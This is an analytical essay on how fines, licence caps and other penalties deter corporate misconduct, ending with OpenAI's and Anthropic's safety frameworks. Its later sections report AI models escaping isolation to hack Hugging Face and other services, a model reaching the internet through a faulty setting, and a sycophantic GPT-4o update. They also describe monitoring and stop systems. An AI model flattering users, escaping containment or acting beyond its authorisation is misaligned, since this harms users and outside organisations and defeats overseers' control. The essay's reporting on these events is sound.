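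Monzo's fine shows how easily a regulator can fall short of this. The FCA's usual method produced a penalty of £805,250 for VREQ breaches that had earned the bank about £4.5 million. A calculating bank would have accepted that penalty even if it was certain to get caught. With the extra £10 million and the discount for settling early, this part of the fine came to about £7.6 million. The expected fine would then exceed the revenue only if the chance of getting caught was above 60 per cent, and the FCA thought such breaches were likely to go undetected. But revenue overstates the gain, because serving customers costs money. If a fifth of the revenue was profit, a 12 per cent chance of getting caught would be enough for the expected fine to exceed the gain.

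Cerebral forfeited $3.652 million, a sum prosecutors calculated from its extra revenue. If prosecutors eventually waive the deferred fine, the company will have given up roughly what it gained and nothing more. A company facing those terms has no financial reason to obey the rules unless it expects to be caught every time.

The formula assumes that someone weighed the gain from breaking a rule against the expected fine. Nobody at Starling seems to have decided to break its VREQ for £900,000 of income, so the threat of a £29 million fine could work only by making the bank more careful. If better testing would have cut the risk of that fine from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, the bank could have justified spending up to £1.45 million on it. But managers will pay to reduce a risk only if they know it exists.

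### Fines beside the money involved

| Company | Penalty | Compared with | Share | What else it lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zenefits | More than $11 million to the states | More than $565 million raised in 2014 and 2015 | 2% | Its founder; more than half its valuation |
| Cruise | About $2.1 million | More than $10 billion spent by GM | 0.02% | Its driverless permits |
| Cerebral | $3.65 million, with a further $2.9 million deferred | Money raised | Under 2% | Its chief executive; prescriptions for controlled drugs |
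| N26 | €4.25 million in 2021, about $5 million | Close to $1.8 billion raised by 2024 | 0.3% | Most of its new customers for two and a half years |
| Monzo | £21.1 million | Annual revenue of £154 million in 2022 | 14% | High-risk customers |

Zenefits' state penalties were about 18 per cent of its annual recurring revenue at the end of 2015, but a very small share of the money it had raised. Comparing a fine with money raised helps show whether a company can absorb it, while comparing it with revenue helps show how much it will hurt. Neither comparison measures what the company gained from the breach, which investigators seldom work out.

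### Licences, jobs and prison

The fictional company that sells without licences shows why fines have so little effect on investors. It has a one-in-ten chance of being sold for $2 billion and otherwise ends up worthless, yet the fund that owns 40 per cent of it gains $40 million more on average than if the company obeyed the licensing rules.

A worthless company cannot pay a fine, so a fine affects the fund only if the company succeeds. An $11 million fine that was certain to follow success would reduce the fund's average gain by just $440,000. To cancel the $40 million advantage, the fine would have to be $1 billion, or $2 billion if the company had an even chance of escaping it. Losing its licence before the sale would also cost the company the full $2 billion, so an even chance of losing it would cancel the advantage. Regulators rarely fine a company anything close to its full value,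 but they do suspend licences, as California did with Cruise.

The threat is weaker if a company can move its operations elsewhere. Uber moved its self-driving cars to Arizona the day after California revoked their registrations. Officials may also hesitate to close a service that many people use.

A founder can lose a job as well as money. Conrad lost his job and about $67 million of the value of his shares, but he had already made more than $10 million by selling some. Such sales protect part of a founder's wealth if the business fails or its shares collapse in value. A founder can't, however, share a prison sentence with investors or pass it on to the company. Ruthia He's six-year prison sentence was the harshest personal penalty in any of the cases.

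American authorities have also pursued individuals in other cases. The Department of Justice's *United States Files Complaint Against Dave Inc. and CEO Jason Wilk* announced a civil suit accusing a cash-advance company and its co-founder of deceptive advertising. The law firm Cadwalader took the indictment of a senior executive at Balt USA over alleged bribery as a sign that prosecutors are prioritizing individuals.

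A settlement discount makes the penalty smaller, but it can also make detection more likely if it persuades companies to report themselves. If a 30 per cent discount raised the chance that a breach comes to light from 20 to 60 per cent, the average fine per breach would roughly double. The FCA's 30 per cent discount rewards companies for settling quickly once they are already under investigation, so it does not encourage self-reporting in this way. The Justice Department came closer to rewarding self-reporting in the Cerebral case, where prosecutors withheld credit for voluntary disclosure because the company had not come forward.

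### How breaches came to light

| Breach | Began | Came to light | Delay | How |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zenefits' macro | June 2013 | Winter of 2015–16 | About 2½ years | An executive told company lawyers during a review that journalists had prompted |
| Greyball in Portland | December 2014 | March 2017 | 27 months | Journalists |
| Starling's sanctions check | July 2017 | March 2021 in part; January 2023 in full | 3½ to 5½ years | The FCA, then the bank |
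| Monzo's VREQ breaches | August 2020 | February to September 2021 | 6 to 13 months | The bank |
| Cerebral's prescribing targets | Early 2021 | Spring 2022 | About a year | Journalists |
| Starling's VREQ breaches | September 2021 | July 2022 | 10 months | The bank |
| Cruise's silence about the dragging | 3 October 2023 | Within three weeks | Under a month | Another agency told the DMV |

Journalists exposed most of the deliberate evasion, usually with help from insiders. Companies reported failures of their controls themselves, sometimes slowly. No competitor is known to have exposed any of these breaches, though competitors have the motive and the knowledge to do so. The delays in the table are probably shorter than the average for all breaches, because the table cannot include breaches that nobody has found.

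Penalties are weaker when they come late. By the time Portland learned about Greyball, Uber had been operating there legally for almost two years, so the city could no longer use that knowledge to keep the company out.

Violations may be getting easier to detect. Law360's *With Data And AI, Whistleblowers Set Off An FCA Tidal Wave* reports that whistleblowers increasingly use AI to search public data for possible violations of the False Claims Act, an American law against defrauding the government. BuzzFeed News did something similar by hand when it compared Zenefits' sales with a state licence database. Experts cited by Law360 say the new methods also produce more false accusations.

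Detection is no use without enforcement, though. A company deciding whether to break a rule has to multiply the chance of getting caught by the chance that the authorities then see the case through. *Trump administration has dropped or reversed 205 corporate enforcement cases* (Jaeger, 2026) reports a count by the campaign group Public Citizen that includes criminal investigations, lawsuits and settlements that companies had already agreed to. The count does not show how far the chance of punishment has fallen, because that also depends on how many cases went ahead.

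### N26 and the cap on new customers

Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, intervened more directly at N26, an app-based bank founded in Berlin in 2013. In May 2021 it ordered N26 to fix its money-laundering controls and appointed a special commissioner to monitor the work. In June it fined the bank €4.25 million for filing many suspicious transaction reports late. The reports dated from 2019 and 2020, according to Verdict.

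Finextra's *N26 puts a positive spin on BaFin customer cap*, citing the Financial Times, reports that N26 was adding about 170,000 customers a month that year. In October N26 announced that it had raised $900 million at a valuation of $9 billion. That week it told customers that it had agreed to a temporary limit of 50,000 to 70,000 new customers a month.

The formal order set the limit at 50,000. BaFin (2021) explained that N26's shortcomings in managing the risks of its computer systems and outside suppliers were "due to the bank's substantial growth". The limit would also free resources for checking customers' identities and monitoring their payments. BaFin capped N26's mortgage-backed lending at €500 million and extended the special commissioner's role as well. According to FF News, the newspaper Handelsblatt reported around this time on a list of about 1,600 N26 accounts, opened between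 May 2019 and July 2021, that fraudsters had apparently used for fake shops and eBay sales.

The restrictions lasted longer than N26 had hoped. Italy's central bank separately stopped it from taking new customers in March 2022 (Retail Banker International, *German regulator extends measures at N26*). BaFin extended its own cap in July 2023, finding "some progress" but continuing deficiencies (AML Intelligence, *Fresh blow for N26 as German watchdog prolongs 50K cap*, 2023). It raised the limit to 60,000 that December (date from Eulerpool, *N26 Gets Green Light*) and removed it on 1 June 2024. The special commissioner was to stay until the end of the year (Financial IT, *N26 Welcomes BaFin’s Lift of Its Growth Restriction*, 2024).

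The cap cost N26 far more than the fine. At its 2021 pace of 170,000 new customers a month, the bank would have signed up about 5.3 million between November 2021 and May 2024, but the cap allowed only 1.6 million. The difference of 3.7 million probably overstates the loss, since N26 might not have kept up that pace and could not have grown in Italy anyway. N26 also spent more than €100 million on compliance over two years, according to Sifted's *N26 growth limits lifted by German financial regulator* (2024), which is over 23 times the fine.

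After BaFin lifted the cap in 2024, N26 reported faster growth (CIJ News, *German fintech N26 reports growth surge following regulatory easing*, 2025), but BaFin soon intervened again. A special audit in 2024 and a review of that year's accounts found that N26 still lacked a proper business organisation. Bloomberg Law's *N26 Hit With BaFin Monitor in Fresh Setback for Digital Lender* (2025) quoted BaFin's finding of "serious deficiencies, particularly in risk and complaint management". In December 2025 BaFin imposed another monitor and new restrictions, including higher capital requirements and a ban on new Dutch mortgages (Sacra, *BaFin Measures Hinder N26 Growth*).

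Mike Dargan became N26's chief executive in April 2026. By November, the bank had about six million revenue-generating customers and wanted at least twelve million by 2030 (Hesse, 2026, *N26 will für deutlich mehr Kunden zur Hausbank werden*). A dpa-AFX news agency report, *N26 will Kundenzahl bis 2030 mindestens verdoppeln* (2026), described this as a return to growth after several difficult years.

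### Whether a cap works better than a fine

When controls have fallen behind growth, a cap on new customers addresses the cause more directly than a fine does. N26 could pay its €4.25 million fine out of investors' money and keep expanding. Under the cap, it missed out on up to 120,000 new customers for every month it delayed repairing its controls, which gave the people who wanted growth a reason to want better controls. BaFin could also check compliance by counting new accounts.

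But a cap on new customers turns away mostly harmless people and does nothing about suspicious customers the bank already has. It also gives managers a reason to focus on whatever will get it lifted. BaFin criticised N26's risk management in 2021 and again in 2025, which fits that concern but does not prove it. The 2025 problems extended to areas such as complaints, and the repairs to the bank's money laundering controls may well have lasted. BaFin also imposed the cap together with a special commissioner and detailed orders, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement was due to the cap.

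A cap is a poor remedy for deliberate evasion. Uber could have hidden 50 drivers from inspectors as easily as 5,000.

BaFin still uses both light and heavy measures. IT Finanzmagazin's *Bafin* (2026) reported in August that the regulator had fined the financial companies Wise, bunq and BforBank just €71,500 in total. The same month, ntv's *Startup Raisin droht heftiger Ärger mit der Bafin* (2026) reported that BaFin might send a special commissioner to the savings start-up Raisin over possible weaknesses in its defences against money laundering.

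### Conduct after the penalty

Most of the companies improved the control that had failed. PwC found that Zenefits' new licensing software worked, and Portland's inspectors found no sign that Uber was still evading them. But the changes tended to be narrow. Regulators had to intervene at N26 a second time, and Transport for London acknowledged that Uber had improved but refused it a licence again two years after the first refusal.

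The founders studied by Dyck and colleagues kept starting companies after being accused of fraud, but the investors studied by Lyu and Shen became more careful after financing a scam. Neither study separates the effect of official penalties from that of bad publicity.

### Delve and the market for certificates

Regulators often rely on outside reviewers, whose independence depends partly on who receives their reports. The FCA's skilled person and BaFin's special commissioner report to the regulator. Many companies instead pay a reviewer for a certificate to show their customers, and they usually want a quick, favourable result.

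Delve, a San Francisco start-up founded in 2023, sold software that it said could get companies certified in days using AI. One common certificate is a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's security controls. By July 2025 Delve had more than 500 customers and had just raised $32 million, according to Insight Partners' *Delve Raises $32M Series A to Build AI Agents for Compliance* (2025). Its valuation reached $300 million.

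In December 2025 an anonymous email told several hundred customers that Delve had leaked their audit reports and that the reports were fraudulent. The following March a customer using the pseudonym DeepDelver (2026) published the article *Delve*, which alleged, among other things, that the company supplied minutes of board meetings that had never happened, wrote auditors' conclusions for them, used audit firms that approved the results without real checks, and generated identical reports for all its clients. Corporate Compliance Insights pointed out that a report written before anyone has gathered evidence doesn't prove anything.

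DeepDelver also said that Delve's price fell from $15,000 to $6,000 during one sales negotiation. By the same account, DeepDelver's employer, a Delve customer, then adopted security policies that it knew were inaccurate, because it did not have time to rewrite them.

Delve denied faking evidence or signing reports, and said independent, licensed auditors issued the reports. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, its chief executive, Kaushik, blamed a cyberattack by someone who had bought the product under false pretences. He called some of the claims fabricated and said every compliance platform uses templates. But he conceded that Delve had "moved quickly to scale" and fallen short of its own standards. Delve dropped some audit firms, stopped all automation that interacted with audits, and offered customers new audits for free.

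Delve's reply does not settle whether the audits were real. Templates could explain why companies' policies look alike, but not why independent auditors would write their conclusions in the same words. Kaushik described the leaked spreadsheet as Delve's own, which supports its authenticity, and how someone obtained it does not affect whether the audits were real. But the accuser is anonymous, and Delve's changes are consistent with either carelessness or fraud.

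The start-up accelerator Y Combinator, which had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory. Delve's co-founder Selin Kocalar called this "parting ways", according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). But Hills reported that Y Combinator's chief executive said the accelerator had asked Delve to leave because trust had broken down. ShowBiz & Sports Lifestyle reported that Delve is also a defendant in a lawsuit over a data breach at Mercor, a company that hires people to train AI. No court or regulator is known to have ruled on the fraud allegations.

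The AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, has since given guidance to the accountants who review one another's SOC 2 work, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. CertPro reports that it planned to expand its oversight of those reviews from June 2026. Lema AI's *The gap in AICPA peer review for new CPA firms* points out that a new audit firm's first review is ordinarily due 18 months after it enrols, so the firm can issue reports until then without another accountant having to check its work.

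## OpenAI: safety testing under launch pressure

Most of the companies described so far broke government rules, but OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, wrote most of its safety rules itself and usually decides whether a new model satisfies them. Critics have accused it of breaking these rules, rewriting them and rushing the testing they require. OpenAI has admitted some failures in detail, but other accusations come from anonymous staff or second-hand reports.

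### The India test

In 2022 Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, tested GPT-4 in India through its search engine, Bing, before OpenAI released the model. The two companies had set up a joint safety board to review AI systems before release, but Microsoft went ahead without the board's approval. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing*, which summarises an investigation by The New Yorker, reports that OpenAI had advised against the test. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed it after the investigation appeared.

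On this account, Microsoft plainly broke a rule, and OpenAI responded weakly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not mention the test at a board meeting, and one director, Tasha McCauley, heard about it informally afterwards. The researcher Jacob Hilton said the episode had been "kind of completely ignored". Madhyamam also reports that nobody told OpenAI's leadership at the time, so it is unclear how much Altman knew. *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* suggests that the test contributed to his dismissal the following year, and notes that OpenAI's lead counsel rejected the allegations.

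### Dismissing Altman, and taking him back

OpenAI began as a non-profit, and in 2023 the non-profit's directors still controlled the business. They dismissed Altman on 17 November, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Within five days Altman had his job back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

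According to Futurism, the directors reportedly thought OpenAI paid too little attention to safety under Altman. A law firm that later reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety. The two explanations overlap, because directors can't judge whether the company's safety procedures work if they don't hear about a breach like the one in India.

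Unlike Kalanick at Uber, Altman did not control the board, which had the legal power to dismiss him. But the board could not make his dismissal last, because the company would have lost most of its staff.

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control, and its Safety and Security Committee kept the power to stop a model from being released. This is formally a strong check, but directors who used it against a popular launch could face the same resistance as in 2023.

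### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems more intelligent than themselves. It promised to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* cites a Fortune report that the team never received the promised computing power. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned in May 2024. *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (Axios, 2024) quotes his statement that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The other leader, Ilya Sutskever, left the same month, and OpenAI disbanded the team.

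OpenAI could fall a long way behind on this promise before anyone could prove that it had broken it. The promise had no yearly schedule, so OpenAI could in principle have made up the difference by the middle of 2027. It also covered a fixed amount of computing power rather than a fixed share, so if OpenAI's total grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2 per cent of it. But OpenAI disbanded the team within a year, which makes it hard to believe that the computing power was merely late, and if Fortune's sources were right, OpenAI broke the promise.

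More safety staff left that year, including Miles Brundage in October and Lilian Weng in November. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher, told Fortune (2024) he thought OpenAI was fairly close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) but was not ready for the consequences. He described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about the risks. Kokotajlo could not speak for everyone who resigned, and people also leave for other reasons. Weng, for example, joined a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer.

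### Testing GPT-4o to a deadline

OpenAI had also promised the White House in 2023 that it would test new models rigorously. In spring 2024, it was preparing to launch GPT-4o, the model that would power ChatGPT. It had a new procedure for testing whether a model could help cause a catastrophe, but some safety staff felt pressured to speed through it to meet a May launch date, three people told The Washington Post in a report carried by the Sun Journal. Testers completed the work in one week. OpenAI had invited employees to a party celebrating the product before testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one employee told the newspaper. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

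By these accounts, OpenAI shortened its testing but did not skip it. The promise to the White House set no minimum testing time, so one rushed week did not clearly break it. The timing of the party is more troubling, because it suggests managers considered the launch settled before they had any results. Testers in that position can still find a serious problem, but they know reporting it will upset plans everyone else has already made.

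### The update that flattered users

A year later OpenAI published a much fuller account of how a launch went wrong, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On 24 and 25 April 2025 it had released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The scores combine several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on how often users clicked "thumbs up" or "thumbs down". People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this probably rewarded flattery. OpenAI also made other changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. It concluded that the changes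 together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who got the new version seemed to like it, judging by their reactions and usage. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, however, said that the model "felt" slightly off. They were worried about its tone but did not specifically report sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy.

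OpenAI followed the favourable data rather than the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

The A/B test was a poor check on this update because OpenAI had trained the model to please users, and the test in effect measured whether it did. A good result was likely whether the model had become more useful or just more flattering. The testers' doubts were vague, but all the other evidence in the review depended on users' approval or on tests that did not measure sycophancy.

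OpenAI broke no launch rule. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with deliberate misuse. OpenAI's published guide to model behavior discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no control to enforce that guidance. OpenAI then made its launch procedure stricter, promising to treat problems such as deception and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch even when A/B test results look good.

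Flattery may also help a chatbot company grow. Cerebral pushed prescriptions to keep its patients, and a chatbot company has a similar reason to keep a model that people enjoy talking to. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that ChatGPT's managers had set a goal in October of raising daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. It had also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Its earlier reporting on such users prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) on OpenAI and sycophancy. These cases do not show how often ChatGPT causes a crisis, since some of the people might have become ill anyway. The growth goal also came months after the April update, so it does not explain that update. But OpenAI acknowledged that people had begun to use ChatGPT for very personal advice and that this had not been a primary focus of its safety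 work.

### A clause about rivals

Ten days before that update, OpenAI had published a new version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the policy under which it tests its strongest models for severe risks. The framework defines two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. OpenAI may not release a model rated High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model rated Critical also needs adequate safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends which safeguards to use. OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees their decisions.

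The 2025 version also allowed OpenAI to "adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce any adjustment publicly, and to ensure it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its own safeguards at "a level more protective", according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025).

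A reasonable argument for such a clause is that once a rival has given the public a system that can help with an attack, OpenAI's caution protects people much less and may send customers to the less careful company. But a second unsafe system can do further harm, especially if it has more users or is easier to use. And if every developer adopted a similar clause, the least careful one could free all the others from their promises. Critics were already accusing OpenAI of lowering its standards to launch faster. That month, twelve former employees argued in a court filing that its planned restructuring would encourage it to cut more corners.

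This was open revision. OpenAI published the clause before using it, so outsiders could object, although they had no power to stop it.

### GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first that the company treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' promises, alleged that OpenAI had released it without some of the safeguards that this rating required. These safeguards were meant to protect against the model itself deceiving its developers, hiding its abilities or sabotaging safety research.

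OpenAI replied that it needed the disputed safeguards only if a model combined High cybersecurity ability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this autonomy. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI accepted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report published with the model. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (Gallagher) gives the Midas Project's side. In the safety report's introduction, OpenAI said it was activating the safeguards that went with the High rating, but on page 29 it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

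The critics seem to have the better reading. Two outside analysts, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, examined the wording and did not find it ambiguous. Even if it were ambiguous, OpenAI could have amended the framework before the launch instead of explaining its interpretation in a document published on launch day.

OpenAI also treated uncertainty about two of GPT‑5.3‑Codex's capabilities differently. It admitted in the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold for cybersecurity, but applied that rating as a precaution. It also had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, but assumed that the model lacked this capability. OpenAI had some grounds for this, because substitute tests had not shown autonomy and its Safety Advisory Group agreed. The Midas Project, however, pointed out that an older, less advanced OpenAI model already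 led international rankings for completing tasks independently.

No official body has ruled on the allegation. A California law had required large developers to follow their published frameworks since January, but the state's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation. OpenAI either broke its rule, as critics allege, or, if its own account is right, interpreted an unclear rule in its own favour at launch.

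### The promise to halt development

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities and had deliberately reduced some of their safeguards. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that they had also hacked four other services. OpenAI wrote in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face.

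The models had reportedly operated by themselves for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now that OpenAI clearly had a model with long-range autonomy.

Some experts went further and said the models appeared to have reached the Critical level. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" of any such model until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model is Critical if it can independently find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. Johnston thought the July models met a plain reading of this definition, but conceded that the framework mentions flaws "of all severity levels" and that those used in July might not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not answer when asked whether the models were Critical, according to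 Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*. It said it was conducting a review and would publish the results.

It had also become less clear whether the framework was legally binding. In May OpenAI had published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its duties under the Californian and European laws. A company with two frameworks may be able to break a promise in the voluntary one without breaking the law.

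### The August pause

OpenAI stopped some work immediately after the July breach. It then found preliminary evidence that Astra, a model still in development, might be Critical in cybersecurity, and decided on 7 August to treat this as a real possibility. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company had paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and was holding back its largest planned training run. Many tasks involving Astra remained paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems, but some training and testing continued under the strictest controls.

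Whether this kept the promise to halt depends on those controls. The framework allows development to resume once OpenAI has specified safeguards good enough for a Critical model, and OpenAI did not say in August whether it had done so. The pause still caused what OpenAI described as "great cost and delays" to its research. OpenAI also said it would revise the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company stressed it was tightening its standards as its models improved, not simply reacting to the breach.

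OpenAI also admitted a gap in its monitoring. Before July, it had concentrated on the uses it considered riskiest and had not monitored every training run in which a model could use software tools. This control seems to have fallen behind growth, as at Monzo and Starling, though here the models' abilities had grown as well as the company. The new rules required monitoring for all training and testing with tools once a model was at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had recently released. For Astra, they covered every use with tools. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it covered, which gives a company under pressure to launch a reason to monitor less.

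### Eleven days in September

On 20 September, a model in training got limited internet access through a faulty setting and sent questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that the new monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the task after two and a half hours. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause and added two independent barriers.

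The detection was quick, but the response was slower than the standard OpenAI had announced in August. Staff who received a top-priority alert were supposed to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If this alert was top-priority, they responded about two hours late.

In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It works even if the researchers' own programs have no stop function, and the models also stop if Control Room fails. But most of the delay in September seems to have come before anyone gave the order, and Control Room doesn't shorten that part. OpenAI's other change is more relevant because it stops a task automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

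OpenAI set out the whole arrangement in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next:

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated systems | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | Staff, for everyday work | Training the model to behave as intended, automatic filters, monitoring |
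| Public release | Customers | The same training and filters, plus investigation of misuse afterwards |

The middle stage has its own risks, because the model can reach the internet, staff messages and OpenAI's source code before the public can use it. OpenAI said it monitored all use of its frontier models at this stage. It also lets any employee propose disclosing an incident, but if people disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

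Since September OpenAI has also been working towards "safety cases", which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to operate, as used in aviation and nuclear power. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead, whereas in April 2025 testers' doubts had to outweigh favourable data. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run of this kind. Full safety cases are still a goal, which the paper calls an "aspirational north star".

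### Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports in which OpenAI justified its major launches, resigned after three and a half years and explained why in The Atlantic in early October. His main argument, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), is that OpenAI's practice of releasing a product, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards "guarantees periodic failures", and that those failures get bigger as the systems become more capable.

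OpenAI's history supports much of this. Trial and error can work tolerably well when a mistake is easy to reverse, as with the flattering update, which OpenAI withdrew within days. But in July, the models had broken into other organisations' computers before OpenAI could correct anything.

Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which have several layers of protection so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. He wrote that his former colleagues tried to make good choices, but that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. He told NPR that the company's "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

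OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers, improving its monitoring and making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). Only the last point deals with Robinson's complaint about speed. Better evidence that OpenAI would slow down for safety came that same week, when it shelved the launch of a new Astra model that had failed the company's own safety tests. This is the clearest case in which OpenAI gave up a launch because of a test result, but it is a single case, and it came when the company was under intense public scrutiny.

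### Limits for every developer

OpenAI also argues that a company that slows down alone can fall behind its competitors. At the end of November, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed that all leading developers accept shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. At each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further. The limits could change as people learned more about safety.

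Shared limits address the same problem as the 2025 clause about rivals. The clause lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor is careless, while shared limits would hold the competitor to the same standard. OpenAI suggested measuring how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests, to help decide when the model has reached a limit. It wanted the first safety check to cover how well people can monitor a model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI did not specify where the first limit should be or what a developer would have to do to pass the check.

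## Anthropic: rewriting its own scaling policy

Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI researchers and develops the Claude models, withdrew its best-known safety commitment in February 2026. Since 2023 it had promised to stop training or releasing models if its safeguards fell behind their abilities. Its main reason for the change was that caution by one developer does little good if the others carry on, which resembles the argument for OpenAI's clause about rivals. Anthropic changed its policy openly rather than evading it. It announced and explained the change, and said it was acting before its models reached the levels at which the old promise would be hardest to keep.

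### If-then promises

The promise was part of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic published in September 2023. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research institute GovAI, the policy was the first frontier safety framework, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones.

Anthropic set conditions in advance. If a model gained a certain dangerous ability, such as helping people with little training to make a biological weapon, the company had to have a matching set of safeguards in place. It called these sets AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 applied to the models of 2023. ASL-3 required stronger protection against theft of the model and better defences against misuse. If the safeguards were not ready in time, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible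 Scaling Policy v3* reprints an exchange in which Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, quoted this line to a critic who thought the conditions for a pause were unclear.

The promise always had an exception. At first Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could do so if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

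The policy did change what Anthropic built. Anthropic (2026) credits it with pushing the company to develop classifiers, programs that block dangerous questions and answers. In May 2025 Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, although it had not established that the model needed them.

### The missing definition of ASL-4

Anthropic revised the policy three times before 2026. It published a list of its own lapses with version 2.0 in October 2024. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it dealt with the late tests partly by extending the interval between rounds from three months to six. It explained that rushing makes the tests worse, which is reasonable, but the change also made the rule easier to keep.

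The next revision caused a dispute. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. The order mattered because a company with a model waiting for release has a reason to write an easy standard. When Claude Opus 4 came out under ASL-3, a journalist pointed out that Anthropic had not kept this promise. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, and later that its current policy described the abilities that would require ASL-4. It had not published the "warning sign" tests that were also part of the original promise.

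Anthropic had dropped the promise in version 2.1, two months before the launch. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records a decision "not to maintain" it, on the grounds that dangerous abilities do not fall neatly into levels. The change was public but easy to miss, because the summary on Anthropic's website described version 2.1 as "minor updates" and mentioned only a vaguer replacement, a promise to reconsider all the thresholds whenever safeguards went up a level.

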